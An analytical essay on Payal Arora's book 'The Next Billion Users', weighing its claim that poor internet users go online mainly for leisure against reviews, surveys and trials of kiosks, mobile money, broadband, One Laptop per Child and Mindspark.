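# Payal Arora's "The Next Billion Users: Digital Life Beyond the West" (2019)

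## The book's argument, its research and its reviews

*The Next Billion Users: Digital Life Beyond the West* (Harvard University Press, February 2019), by the digital anthropologist Payal Arora, is about how poor people outside the West, most of them young, use the internet. The "next billion users" are the people, mostly in poorer countries, who are coming online after the first half of humanity. Arora argues that they go online mainly for entertainment, friendship, romance and play, like everyone else, and that aid agencies and technology companies have been planning for more studious users.

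Arora was born in India, has a doctorate from Columbia University and was teaching at Erasmus University Rotterdam when the book came out. By late 2023 she was Professor of Inclusive AI Cultures at Utrecht University, according to a short CV (Arora, 2023). She has inside knowledge of the projects she criticises. She had worked as a research liaison for Hewlett-Packard and the World Bank, according to BREAKER's interview *The Next Billion Tech Users Are Just Like the Rest of Us* (2019), published the month before the book.

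Those projects belong to a field called ICT4D, "information and communication technologies for development", which covers attempts to reduce poverty with computers, phones or the internet. Arora's first job in the field was on a scheme for computer kiosks in southern India, whose planners pictured farmers checking crop prices and children teaching themselves English. Facebook used similar examples to promote its internet.org programme. The Economist's *How the pursuit of leisure drives internet use*, a briefing from June 2019, quotes the programme's website on the farmer who needs a weather report and the child without textbooks. In The Nation's *The Race for Global Internet Access Is Not a Zero-Sum Game*, the reviewer Evan Malmgren identified three assumptions behind such plans: that poor people suffer mainly from a lack of connection to the rest of the world, that they will put a connection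 to practical use once they have it, and that an information economy can make up for an unequal material one. Arora challenges all three, but most of the book concerns the assumption about practical use.

### The leisure divide and the virtuous poor

Researchers usually speak of two digital divides. One is unequal access to a signal, a device and money for data. The other is unequal skill, starting with literacy. Arora adds a leisure divide, which is harder to define. The definition that Theodore Kinni quotes in strategy+business' *A new view of the fortune at the bottom* is about understanding "what the global poor want from their digital life". Malmgren, in The Nation, reads the divide as an imbalance in people's ability to make the most of their free time. Arora told BREAKER that part of it is that "we don't even look at" what poor people do on their phones.

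Unequal freedom to enjoy oneself online is an inequality among users, like unequal access, and a survey could in principle measure it. Planners' ignorance of what poor people enjoy is a separate problem, and the fault lies with the planners. The two are presumably connected because planners who never see poor people's leisure will never count its absence as a loss.

Planners instead see the "virtuous utilitarian", Arora's name for an imagined poor person who goes online to study, find work or get health information. She had written about this figure six years before the book with Nimmi Rangaswamy, a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in India. In *Digital leisure for development*, they complain that the field treats a phone as a development tool when someone uses it to get a small loan but not a ring tone, and counts mobile money when migrants use it to send wages home but not to buy a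 ticket to a cricket match.

Arora attributes the figure's survival mostly to funding. Connecting villages is expensive and funders want economic results, so researchers measure those and treat the rest as anecdote. When a farmer looks at pornography instead of crop prices, aid agencies are "at a loss to justify further funding", in a line from the book quoted by The Nation.

She also thinks the planners have a mistaken theory of need. In the model associated with the psychologist Abraham Maslow, people meet their needs for food and shelter before turning to other wants. But Arora told BREAKER that the young people she studied commonly skipped a meal to buy more mobile data. The Economist cites a similar finding from the pollster Latinobarómetro, that one in three Latin Americans who eat only one meal a day uses a smartphone. That shows how much very poor people value phones, but not why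 they value them.

Arora then turns to a moral question, "Is productivity a moral requirement of poverty?", and expects the answer no. A family in Rotterdam doesn't have to justify its broadband by the children's exam results. But her two defences of leisure are in tension. In the book and the interviews around it, she mostly treats pleasure as worth having for its own sake. Arora (2012), in *The leisure divide*, relies much more on what play leads to: people pick up skills, take low-stakes risks, and may find new ways to earn. Arora and Rangaswamy add a historical case. Radio was introduced to rural India in the 1930s to fight illiteracy, and became part of daily life only when it began to cater to villagers who wanted entertainment. An agency can use the argument from skills to justify spending, and evidence could refute it. But that argument also makes productivity the standard again,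 because it values play for making people more capable.

Arora also objects to experimenting on the poor, who, she told BREAKER, "definitely need less innovation". She says they are treated like dying patients in a clinical trial, on whom doctors feel free to try anything because there is nothing left to lose, when in fact the poor have everything to lose. She argues that pilot projects in new technology are likely to fail, and that a failure in a poor country uses up money that could have gone into reforming institutions. One of her examples is One Laptop per Child, a scheme to equip schoolchildren with cheap computers. In an excerpt from the book, Engadget's *Hitting the Books* (2019), she argues that governments have also long tested surveillance techniques on poor communities, from fingerprinting in British India to India's present biometric identity scheme.

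The phrase "less innovation" is too strong if taken literally. M-Pesa, which lets people in remote parts of Africa send money by phone, was an innovation. Hans Dembowski mentions it in D+C's *No level playing field* as a stock example of empowerment. The pricing of Jio, an Indian mobile network, was also an innovation. It set off a price war in which mobile data became 94% cheaper, according to The Economist, and Arora credits Jio with understanding what its customers wanted. Judging by her examples, she is really objecting to unproven devices sold as replacements for teachers, doctors or public institutions.

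### What the research consists of

Arora has studied these users for about two decades through fieldwork, interviews and consulting, but in much more depth in some countries than in others. Her evidence is strongest for India. Besides the kiosk project, which Hewlett-Packard began in 2002, she spent eight months in Almora, starting in 2009. This Himalayan town had got broadband a year before, and she interviewed almost a hundred young people there. Arora notes that they came from "diverse economic and social backgrounds", so the Almora findings describe small-town youth in general and only partly the very poor.

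*Fifty Shades of Privacy* (Arora, 2016) and *Slumdog romance* (Arora and Scheiber, 2017) deal with Facebook use among poor people. In a post for LSE, Arora describes the research in Indian slums and Brazilian favelas as joint work with Rangaswamy and Scheiber.

It is harder to tell how much fieldwork Arora did in the other countries. The BREAKER interviewer describes her working in South African townships, and Malmgren places her in the suburbs of Riyadh. The publisher's description, which Arora reproduces on her website, mentions immersion in "factory towns", presumably Chinese ones. None of these accounts gives the length of her stays or the number of people she met. Some passages also rest on documents, regardless of the country. For the excerpt on surveillance in Engadget, which covers India, China and Brazil, Arora drew on a criminologist's history of fingerprinting, a Chinese government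 plan, press reports and the story of how Brazil drafted an internet law. She also mentions Malawi when discussing film piracy, but the publisher does not list it among the places where she did research. It is therefore safer to check the evidence for each passage than to infer it from the country discussed.

Most of the research Arora did herself is ethnography, which means living among people, watching them and talking to them at length. This method is good at revealing people's reasons and things researchers hadn't thought to ask about. A questionnaire would probably not have turned up the Himalayan teenagers in the book who share one computer with common passwords and profiles. But ethnography cannot measure how common a behavior is, since a researcher who spends months in cybercafés meets the people who like cybercafés. This matters for Arora's headline finding, that "play dominates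 work", because it is a claim about quantities.

Measuring how common each use of the internet is requires a survey with a proper sample. The Economist cited one alongside Arora's thesis. In that Pew Research Center survey in sub-Saharan Africa, 85% of respondents said they used the internet to stay in touch with friends and family, and 17% said they used it to take classes. These results fit her thesis well, but respondents could say yes to both, their answers don't show how many hours they spent on each, and a call to a cousin may be about a job. Surveys are also likely to undercount some uses, since few people will tell a pollster how much pornography they watch.

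Neither method shows what a project changed. To find that out, researchers run randomised trials, in which they assign a programme by lot to some people or villages and not to others, then compare the groups. They can then credit any difference in income or test scores to the programme. A trial gives a firm answer, but only about the outcomes its designers chose to measure. If they measured only wages, they would count a kiosk that teenagers enjoyed using as a failure. Still, part of Arora's thesis, that projects failed because planners misread their users, needs this sort of comparison. Fieldwork can make that explanation plausible, but it can't rule out that the projects would have failed anyway because they lacked electricity, content in the local language or someone to do repairs.

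### Who had said it before

Researchers had observed that poor people play online well before 2019. The anthropologist Daniel Miller and the sociologist Don Slater reported in 2000 that Trinidadians had taken to the internet through gossip and public flirting. In 2006, Rangaswamy and Kentaro Toyama described women in Tamil Nadu flocking to a rural kiosk for an online chat with the director of a soap opera. Arora cites both studies in her 2012 article, which already has the leisure divide for its title. Her 2013 article with Rangaswamy is a call for research and contains no new data. In a blog post, *New partnership with Microsoft India Researcher bears fruit*, Arora wrote that she and Rangaswamy had reached similar conclusions through independent fieldwork. Their agreement gives the conclusions some support, since a common worry about ethnography is that findings depend on the researcher.

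Toyama, who co-founded Microsoft's Indian laboratory, later wrote *Geek Heresy* (2015), a well-known book against technology as a cure for poverty. His explanation for failed projects differs from Arora's. He argues that technology amplifies the intentions and abilities that people and institutions already have, so a computer helps a good school but does little for a bad one. In his view, a project can fail even when its users want exactly what it offers. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different remedies. Toyama would improve the school, while a planner who took only the leisure thesis from Arora might just change the computer's content. Arora's remarks about institutional reform suggest that she would agree with Toyama on this.

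### What reviewers made of it

The reviews were mostly positive. In The Nation, Malmgren praised the research but warned casual readers that the material on development projects might seem "wonky and dry". Danny Crichton, in *Who are the next billion users and what do they want?* (2019), wrote that the book spreads a compact thesis over "argumentative vignettes", a fair description of its evidence. Narayanamoorthy (2019), in *The Next Billion Users* in the Journal of Social Media in Society, counted the colonial framing of Western attitudes among the book's strengths. Ebeling (2020), in *Who Gains from Our Online Lives?* in Current History, reviewed it together with Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*.

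The reviewers disagreed about the book's treatment of gender. Malmgren found it thorough. Narayanamoorthy called it a "brief foray" and left it to later scholars to ask whether the internet works differently for women, perhaps by being more liberating. If Narayanamoorthy is right, the gap is serious, because Arora's main argument is that the poor are typical users, and men dominate the leisure spaces she describes.

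The most common complaint is that the thesis is obvious. The Book Review India said Arora's moment of insight was, by her own admission, "quite commonplace in its revelation", and Narayanamoorthy found the arguments "compelling in their banality", apparently as a compliment. The best reply is that planners can still overlook an obvious truth. UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, concedes this about its own work. Its *Connectivity for Refugees* reports that leisure is often among the most prominent uses of a connection, yet very few assessments have looked into it. But this reply supports only the modest claim that poor people like fun as much as anyone. The bolder claims, that leisure outweighs practical use nearly everywhere and that projects failed because they ignored it, aren't obvious and could well be wrong in places.

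Kinni objects in strategy+business that Arora "doesn't offer alternatives" to the business strategies she attacks, such as hackathons and frugal innovation. This is partly unfair, since Kinni's own review quotes her proposal that media conglomerates change their business models so that people with little money can get films and music legally. She also told BREAKER that technology should be designed to assist people and institutions instead of cutting out intermediaries, and to aim at small gains for ordinary users. As she states them, though, these proposals lack costs and designs, so an official who accepted her whole critique would still have trouble deciding what to fund.

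Dembowski, in D+C, thought it "a bit overblown" of Arora to say that governments and international agencies fully endorse the digital revolution as a solution to poverty. Arora can point to plenty of rhetoric, such as US secretary of state John Kerry telling a development summit in 2016 that "investment in the Internet is investment in people". But much of the scepticism came from within the field. Arora and Rangaswamy themselves cite Richard Heeks, a leading ICT4D scholar, for the point that newcomers first go online to call loved ones, look at friends' photos and search for someone to marry. Dembowski seems right about what people in the field believed, but Arora's account of the funding is stronger. If money depends on economic results, staff will write up a project as serving the virtuous utilitarian, even if they have never met such a user.

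### Companies, a prize and the refugee agency

Arora told a conference in Bonn in late 2019 that many technology companies had invited her to discuss the book, and that she was disappointed that development agencies had shown less interest, D+C reports. Arora's online list of her talks supports what she said about companies. It includes talks for KPMG in Mumbai, Liberty Latin America in Panama and Spotify in Stockholm, all between August and November 2019. Aid organisations showed some interest a little later, including through a panel with the Norwegian Refugee Council in 2020 and one for the UN Development Programme in 2021.

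The companies' motive is clear, since people who want entertainment are customers. The book also won the Association of American Publishers' 2020 PROSE award for scholarly works in Business, Management and Finance (PROSE Awards, *2020 award winners*, 2020). In *My Next Billion Users book wins the 2019 PROSE Award*, Arora (2020) welcomed the attention from business and addressed the worry that it would turn the poor into a mere market. She answered that the book gives firms reasons to widen people's choices and keep them safe, "instead of just profit and efficiency". Malmgren's review in The Nation gives reason to doubt this answer, and to doubt that the big platforms needed the book to learn that people enjoy themselves online. Malmgren wrote that they already understand people's appetite for leisure very well, and that they exploit new users in poor countries under cover of altruism.

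Her complaint about aid agencies has since lost some of its force. *The Digital Leisure Divide and the Forcibly Displaced* (Arora, Alencar and colleagues, 2022), written for UNHCR's Innovation Service, surveyed existing research on how displaced people use the internet for pleasure. A second part (Arora, Alencar and colleagues, 2023) reported on interviews, focus groups and workshops with Venezuelans in two shelters in Boa Vista, in northern Brazil, at the end of 2021. UNHCR now names leisure, next to learning and work, among the things displaced people should be able to pursue online. The reports are not independent support for the book, because Arora is the first author of both and the second opens with a quotation from it, but they do show that an agency is willing to use the idea. Arora and colleagues list less loneliness and a possible livelihood among the benefits of leisure. This is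 the older defence of play, which justifies it by practical benefits that an agency can budget for.

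## Internet for villages: entertainment, practical use and income

Arora's doubts about development projects began with the first one she worked on, the scheme in southern India that opens her book. The team set up computer kiosks, funded cybercafés and sent vans carrying computers to remote villages to make people aware of the internet. The goal, in a passage quoted by strategy+business, was to help the poor "leapfrog their way out of poverty". The planners expected farmers to check crop prices, children to learn English and women to look for health information.

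Villagers used the kiosks and vans mostly for entertainment. They played Pac-Man at the kiosks. The organisers had shown free films to attract people to the vans, but the films became the main reason to visit, and people started calling the vans "movie vans". Many café owners valued Orkut, Google's early social network. The Nation quotes Arora as saying it "kept their businesses alive". She writes that many of her later projects had much the same result.

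The story shows that the planners misjudged the villagers, but it is a recollection, with no count of users or hours. The organisers also used the films to attract people, so the vans are weak evidence of what villagers would have chosen for themselves. The café owners' remark deserves more attention than it usually gets. If Orkut users keep a café in business, it is also open to someone who needs to send a job application, so the people chatting were in effect paying for everyone's connection.

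Brazil had a similar experience on a much larger scale. In the late 2000s it opened thousands of subsidised cybercafés, which brought the internet to 60% of poor neighbourhoods, and people used them to watch films, play games and spend time together. The Economist calls the cafés a huge success because people used them this way, though the same behaviour had counted against the project in southern India. Both schemes would satisfy a funder who wanted to get people online, but not one who wanted better-informed farmers. The magazine also cites the anthropologist Juliano Spyer, who found that poor people in the state of Bahia pay for a connection because they see it as a form of social mobility, not because it raises their income, a motive that neither "leisure" nor "practical use" describes very well.

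### Cheap data in India

Most Indian villagers no longer need a kiosk or a van to get online. The mobile network Jio subsidised handsets and data. Its basic phone, which could run apps, sold for 1,500 rupees when a low-end smartphone cost about 3,500. The Economist reports that during the price war that followed, average data use rose tenfold to 8.8 gigabytes per subscriber per month, nearly three times what Americans used on their phones. Mobile broadband subscriptions rose from 218 million at the end of 2016 to 500 million two years later. Google estimated that three-quarters of India's mobile traffic was video.

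This is better evidence for Arora's argument than the kiosks, because no planner chose what people should do with the data. But traffic overstates entertainment, since a minute of video uses far more data than an hour of text messages, and some of the video consists of recipes and school lessons.

The timing of smartphone purchases also doesn't fit the idea that entertainment alone brings poor people online. Wadhwa's *Snapshot of India's youth* reports that only 36% of rural households had a smartphone in 2018, when Jio's price war was well under way. The share almost doubled to 67.6% in 2020–21, when the pandemic moved schooling and much of the economy online and gave families a pressing practical reason to buy a phone. It reached 84% in 2024, according to PrintWeek's *ASER 2024*. Lockdowns also left people with more free time to fill, so the figures can't separate practical motives from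 entertainment.

Indians' internet habits also depend on local data prices. In sub-Saharan Africa, a gigabyte costs 5% of the average monthly income of people in the poorest 40% of households, according to an industry analysis cited in the World Bank's latest survey report. At that rate, the Indian average of 8.8 gigabytes a month would cost them 44% of their income.

### Piracy and gold farming

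Much of the entertainment that poor people enjoy is illegal. Arora points out that many places have no cinema and that a DVD can cost a week's wages, so people turn to pirated copies. In India, corner shops load memory cards with pirated films and music for a small fee, and often add the MX Player app to play them. In Angola, where Facebook and Wikipedia offered versions of their services without data charges, users worked out how to share pirated films through them.

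Arora discusses piracy mainly as a matter of power. Rich countries often profit from regional monopolies on films and music, so strict copyright enforcement in a country like Malawi, which lacks a strong film industry, preserves the existing order and stops people from using the internet to get around it. The black-market shops that sell foreign films also distribute local ones, and according to D+C's summary of the argument, national film and music industries would hardly take off without them. That seems too sweeping, because the shops also reduce sales for the local singers they make known, and an established studio probably loses more than a beginner does.

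At least one company, the Indian media group Times Internet, found a way to do business with the pirates' customers. It bought the app MX Player for $140 million in 2018 and built a streaming service into it. The Economist reports that two-thirds of new installations at the time came from memory cards rather than Google's app store. Times Internet's approach is close to the change of business model that Arora asks of media conglomerates. The memory cards also make leisure harder to measure, because a survey of internet use won't pick up someone watching a film offline from a card.

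Gold farming mixes play and work. In many online role-playing games, players must get through a long, tedious early stage to build up the game's currency. Businesses in China have large numbers of young people play these stages repeatedly, then sell the currency to players in rich countries who would rather skip them. D+C notes that other players despise the farmers as cheats, although the customers spend the bought currency. It adds that a few bosses take most of the profit. Malmgren's review in The Nation calls the workplaces sweatshops.

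Arora had written about this blurring in 2012. She argued that leisure supplemented labour in the industrial age but can itself be labour online, and she warned against romanticising an economy that also produces "digital sweatshops". Gold farming undercuts the view among some planners that games waste a connection, since people earn money from it, though on bad terms. It also complicates Arora's claim that play dominates work, because a visitor would count this work as play, and so would most surveys.

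### What people report doing online

The best international figures come from the World Bank's Global Findex, a survey that began in 2011 with questions about bank accounts and payments. Its latest round added questions about phones and the internet. Interviewers spoke to nationally representative samples totalling about 145,000 adults in 141 economies during 2024. Klapper, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the results in *The Global Findex Database 2025*. The table shows how many people in low- and middle-income countries had done each activity in the previous three months.

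| Activity | Share of all adults | Share of internet users |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Used social media | 45% | 80% |
| Read or watched news | 39% | 71% |
| Used learning or training material | 26% | 46% |
| Used government services or information | 18% | 33% |
| Looked or applied for a job | 11% | 20% |
| Earned money through an app or website | 6% | 11% |

The two columns imply that about 56% of adults were online, but the figure elsewhere in the report is 67%, so the averages presumably cover different groups of countries. Several of the report's averages exclude China and Russia, where the interviews took place by phone.

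Social media is the most common use, as Arora would expect. Very few people earn money online, which should worry anyone who funds connections in the hope of quick income. But many people use the internet for news and learning, and nearly half of internet users had looked at learning material. Some users do go online for the worthy, practical purposes that planners imagined, though planners were wrong to imagine people who do only that.

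The list of activities is good evidence for Arora's complaint about what researchers choose to measure. Klapper and colleagues sort online life into communication, information and earning, and their questionnaire has no item for films, music or games. About 7% of internet users had done none of the listed activities. Klapper and colleagues note that these people go online less often than average and suggest that data costs may be limiting their use. That may be right, but someone who uses the internet only to watch cricket highlights and play ludo would also answer no to every item.

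India's Annual Status of Education Report (ASER), a household survey organised by the education charity Pratham, covers a younger and entirely rural group. In 2024 it reached 649,491 children in 17,997 villages, and the nationwide survey included its first section on digital skills, for those aged 14 to 16. ASER Centre's *ASER 2024 National findings* reports that 82.2% of this group could use a smartphone. Of those who could, 76% had used one for social media in the past week and 57% for an educational activity. These are roughly 62% and 47% of all rural 14- to 16-year-olds.

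The 2024 questions did not cover films or games, but those in the 2023 ASER survey did. That survey was smaller, with 34,745 people aged 14 to 18 in 28 rural districts, usually one per state (ASER Centre, *ASER 2023 Main findings*), so its results describe those districts, not all of rural India. ASER Centre's *What did we ask surveyed youth about their current activities?* shows that, among those who could use a smartphone, 78% had watched films, listened to songs or the like in the past week, 56.6% had played games, 90.5% had used social media and 66.1% had done educational activities. These figures are higher than in 2024, but they don't mean that use later fell, because the two surveys covered different ages and districts.

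The most revealing figures in those tables compare students with young people who had left education or never enrolled. The share who had watched films or listened to songs was 78% among those not enrolled and 83.8% among undergraduates. Educational use varied much more, from 26.2% to 80.3%. This fits Arora's picture well and counts against the hope that a phone will turn someone outside school into a student. However, some of the questions were about current studies, so people outside education couldn't easily say yes to them.

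Like the Pew survey of sub-Saharan Africa, these surveys can't show that people use the internet more for leisure than for practical purposes, because many people do both and nobody recorded hours. If 76% of teenagers used social media and 57% did something educational, at least 33% must have done both, and as many as 57% could have. Santosh Sharma, a young schoolteacher in Rajasthan, would count in both groups. She looks up coursework on her phone, but told The Economist that mostly "it is a way to do timepass", Indian English for killing time. A diary of how people spend their time online would measure the balance better than another list of activities.

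The 80% in the table should not all be counted as leisure, because people also use social media for study and business. In the 2023 ASER survey, 45.9% of smartphone users had exchanged study notes through messaging apps during the week. Traders use the platforms to find customers, and Klapper and colleagues cite studies from Pakistan and Oman in which firms that used social media performed better. Those studies don't prove that social media caused the improvement, since well-run firms may be quicker to go online.

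The Economist and Madhav Chavan, Pratham's co-founder, think that entertainment comes first and practical uses grow out of it. Chavan argues that entertainment is an almost universal motivator and that WhatsApp and YouTube led young Indians to master the new technology. The ASER tests partly support this view. In 2023, among young people who could bring a phone to the test, 81.6% could find a given video on YouTube, but only 37.1% could use Google Maps to work out a travel time. Only about a quarter of those who could use a smartphone had ever made a payment, booked a ticket or filled in a form online. Many people that age have little need to do these things, but the skills people learn from entertainment evidently don't automatically carry over to every other use.

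### Effects on income

Even if people go online mainly for fun, a connection may make them better off. Researchers have looked for such gains by comparing people who received a service with similar people who didn't.

In *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers* (2012), Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten tested whether farmers benefit from receiving crop prices and weather information by phone. They ran a randomised trial in 100 villages in Maharashtra, giving some farmers a free subscription to Reuters Market Light, a commercial text message service. These farmers said the service had informed a number of their decisions, and there were small changes in where they sold and how they graded their crops. But on average they did not get significantly better prices, add more value to their crops or lose less to storms than farmers without the subscription. Few farmers in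 the area chose to pay for the service.

This result weakens the planners' favourite example and supports Arora's view that they expected too much from information, but it doesn't support her explanation. These farmers received the prices and said they used them, rather than ignoring them to play games, yet they still earned no more. They may have already known roughly what their crops would fetch, or had no practical way of selling to anyone else, and entertaining content would not have changed either.

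Research on mobile money has found the opposite, though the finding is contested. Kenya's M-Pesa works on basic handsets without the internet. Customers swap cash for phone credit with local agents, many of them shopkeepers. In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money*, Tavneet Suri and William Jack (2016) followed Kenyan households between 2008 and 2014, comparing those that had gained many nearby agents in the early years with those that had gained few. They estimated from differences in later consumption that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, 2% of the Kenyan total, out of poverty. They also estimated that it had enabled 185,000 women to move from farming into business. People could save more easily and get help from relatives when something went wrong.

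Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere (2019), in *Is Fin-Tech the New Panacea for Poverty Alleviation and Local Development?*, rejected these conclusions. They objected that Suri and Jack had ignored how many small businesses fail, how often a new stall just takes customers from an older one, the debts people run up through phone loans, and the profits that go from Kenya to foreign shareholders. The objection about customers is a serious problem for the figure of 185,000 women, because a count of people entering business doesn't subtract those they push out. It matters less for the poverty estimate, which is based on household consumption and so would include some of the neighbours' losses. But agents weren't placed at random, and places that attracted many of them may have been about to prosper anyway, so the direction of the finding is more believable than the exact number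 of households.

M-Pesa is a counterexample to Arora's remark about innovation, and it also limits her claim about play. Its purpose was practical, and poor people took it up in great numbers even though it offered no entertainment. Many similar services have followed. Klapper and colleagues report that by 2024, 40% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa had a mobile money account, while no more than 45% had used the internet in the previous three months. So in the region where poverty is most widespread, one practical service reaches almost as many people as the internet. Arora's claim that play comes first is about going online, and it doesn't extend to everything people do with a phone.

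Neither of these services was an ordinary internet connection, which people can use as they like. The most relevant study of such a connection is from Nigeria. Kalvin Bahia, Pau Castells and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Mobile Broadband Internet*, combined three rounds of a national household survey with operators' records of where they had introduced mobile broadband between 2010 and 2016. After at least a year of coverage, households were consuming about 6% more than they otherwise would have. The share in extreme poverty fell by about 4 percentage points after one year and 7 after two or more. The gains came largely from more people working, particularly women. Bahia and Castells worked for the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, which has an interest in such results. The researchers compared the same households over time, but they couldn't fully rule out that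 operators had chosen to build in areas where incomes were already set to rise.

If the Nigerian estimates are even roughly right, they undercut the planners' assumption that a connection pays off only when people use it for practical purposes. Nobody steered these households towards checking crop prices. They presumably chatted and watched videos, and on average they still ended up better off. Arora can welcome this finding, but it also weakens the pessimistic reading of her kiosk story, which treats gaming as a sign that the project failed economically. Local incomes could have risen while the kiosk was full of people playing games.

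All three studies leave out the value of the enjoyment itself. Klapper and colleagues cite one attempt to measure it. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others estimated that ten digital services, including YouTube and Facebook, were worth more than $2.5 trillion to users in 13 countries, with a larger share of the gains going to people on lower incomes. Not all of that value comes from enjoyment, because the services include Google's search engine.

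## Computers in place of teachers, from Hole-in-the-Wall to AI tutors

The kiosk planners in southern India hoped, among other things, that children would teach themselves English. Arora is especially scornful of later projects that made self-teaching their whole purpose, mainly Hole-in-the-Wall, which put computers in walls for children to use without a teacher, and One Laptop per Child.

### Hole-in-the-Wall

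Hole-in-the-Wall began in 1999 at NIIT, an Indian software and training company. Sugata Mitra, a researcher there, and his team built a computer into the wall between NIIT's New Delhi office and the slum next door, gave the local children no instructions and filmed them with a camera in a tree. Within eight months, children with little schooling could open programs, browse the web and download games and music, as Arora recounts in *Hope in the Wall?* (2010). Mitra called the method "minimally invasive education". With funding from the World Bank Group's arm for private business, a company named HiWEL then set up kiosks elsewhere in India and in Cambodia.

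Mitra wanted to know how much children could learn this way. *Limits to Self-Organising Systems of Learning* (Mitra and Dangwal, 2010) describes an experiment in Kalikuppam, a remote Tamil-speaking village, where children aged 10 to 14 used a kiosk to study basic molecular biology. They worked on their own at first, then with the help of a mediator, an adult who knew no biology. On their own, they did about as well on tests as pupils who had studied the subject in class at a nearby state school of average or lower standing. With the mediator, they caught up with pupils who had studied it in class at a high-performing private school in New Delhi.

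This is the source of the claim that village children taught themselves molecular biology. Arora argues in the book that the project's results were "exaggerated", as strategy+business's review puts it. She had raised more specific objections in *Afterthoughts* (Mitra and Arora, 2010), where each responded to the other's article. The village children had 75 days with the material, and she asked whether the private school had spent as long on it and what else its pupils had learned in that time. She also noted that the village children were still attending ordinary school, and asked how much the mediator had taught them.

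The researchers also didn't assign the children to the three groups at random, so the groups differed in much more than how they learned. The mediator arrived after the children had worked alone, so their later scores reflect extra time as well as extra help. The more impressive result, the match with the Delhi private school, came only with an adult involved. The children learned something difficult, but the experiment is poor evidence that they could do without teachers.

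Arora came across the project by chance during her eight months in Almora, when she found a cement structure with three empty holes near a boys' school. Vandalism had shut down this kiosk within months of its opening in October 2002. Another, in the nearby village of Hawalbagh, lasted until 2007. Teachers there remembered a few boys playing games. The caretaker, who remembered it more fondly, said students had used it for four or five years, with a full-time instructor, until the authorities cut the power over an unpaid electricity bill. Keeping it open would have cost 300 rupees a month, about eight dollars. HiWEL had expected the village head to take over after three years.

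Arora uses these two sites to question whether children can learn without schools, but they are better evidence about maintenance, because an unpaid bill would have closed the Hawalbagh kiosk no matter how well the children were learning.

Arora's argument about access is stronger. At the Hewlett-Packard kiosks where she had worked earlier, the same group of boys often took over, and local people called the kiosks "play stations". HiWEL's own experiments often drew fewer girls than boys. Schools have faults, but they at least give each child a seat. It is odd that Arora counted games against the kiosks in 2010, since the book treats the same behaviour as a lesson about what people want. But she can consistently hold that play is worthwhile and that it doesn't replace basic education.

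Mitra replied that the kiosks were meant for places that lacked good schools and where good teachers didn't want to go, and that the aim was never to free children from school. Mitra had already written about other vandalised kiosks, and was now testing whether local or online mediators could solve some of the problems Arora had found. By 2010 both saw a use for an adult at the kiosk. Arora told The Broker, in *A critique of Hole in the Wall (HiWEL)*, that such adults were in effect teachers, and asked why anyone would want to sit by a kiosk all day.

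The best support for Mitra's side comes from Michael Trucano, a World Bank education specialist with no stake in the project. His *Searching for India's Hole in the Wall* describes an unannounced visit to two kiosks in Delhi. Both were busy, with an adult watching unobtrusively. One boy said he came for the games, and did not seem to notice that they were based on the school curriculum. In a school less than a hundred metres away, about a dozen computers had been locked up for two years because no teacher was trained to use them. Trucano warns against drawing broad conclusions from one afternoon, but without the unsupervised kiosks, those children would realistically have had no computer to use.

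### One Laptop per Child

Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had likened Mitra's kiosks to shared blackboards, presented One Laptop per Child at Davos in January 2005. According to *One Laptop Per Child*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the idea was that poor children would use a $100 computer to teach themselves and each other. Governments paid about $200 per laptop. Peru was the largest customer, with 902,000 laptops.

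Arora's main objection is that the money could have gone into reforming institutions. She told BREAKER that choosing laptops instead "cost these kids an education". The laptops were expensive for Peru, where each cost more than 40% of the roughly $461 spent per primary pupil in 2009. But her argument assumes that a government would otherwise have spent the money on reform, which is hard to know. Peru's spending per primary pupil rose to $733 by 2018, adjusted for inflation, so buying laptops at least didn't stop school spending from growing.

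Peru assigned the laptops to some rural schools by lot, which makes it much easier to tell whether they helped. Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, looked at 318 schools after 15 months. The programme had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and children used them much more at school and at home, but their scores in maths and language did not improve.

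In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) tested whether teachers just needed longer to learn what to do with a laptop. They followed a different set of 531 schools, 296 of which had won laptops, for ten years and found no significant effect on academic performance, finishing primary or secondary school, or entering university. There was some evidence that slightly fewer children in the schools with laptops moved up a grade each year.

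*Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, rules out average gains among second-graders above 0.05 standard deviations in maths and 0.03 in reading. A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread, and a gain of 0.05 would move a child only from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. Some of the comparison schools later received laptops too, which would make any effect look smaller, but they never had more than 0.4 laptops per pupil on average.

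The researchers also surveyed 140 of the schools in 2013 to find out what had gone wrong. Teachers in the laptop schools were more likely than other teachers to have had training, but they were no better at using the machines and used computers in class only a little more. Pupils became much better at using that laptop, but no better at using the internet or at tests of reasoning.

Arora's leisure thesis doesn't explain this failure, because the laptops came with only Tetris and a few other games, had no internet connection, and didn't let children install video games. The survey points instead to teaching that hardly changed, as Toyama's account of technology as an amplifier would predict. The trials also did not test a computer in place of a teacher, since the teachers were still there.

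Better support might have helped, but it is expensive to keep up. Ames (2021) describes a project in Paraguay with 10,000 laptops, a trainer for every school and a full-time repair team. Many people involved in One Laptop per Child considered it one of the most successful, until ongoing costs caused it to fail. Hawalbagh had the same problem on a smaller scale with its electricity bill.

### Mindspark

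Some software has taught poor children well. Mindspark, an Indian program for maths and languages, assesses what each pupil knows and sets lessons and exercises at that level. Many Indian pupils are years behind their textbooks. In one sample from Rajasthan, the average eighth-grader was doing maths at a fourth-grade level, and classmates ranged from second-grade to eighth-grade level, too wide a range for a teacher to cover with one textbook.

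In *Disrupting Education?* (2019), Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian tested the program on 619 pupils in Delhi who had signed up for it. About half won a place by lottery, which let them attend after-school centres for 90 minutes a day, six days a week (Chicago Policy Review, *Digital Tutoring Could Deliver a Tailored Education for Every Child*). After four and a half months, the winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than the other pupils in maths and 0.23 higher in Hindi. The maths gain would take a median pupil to about the 64th percentile.

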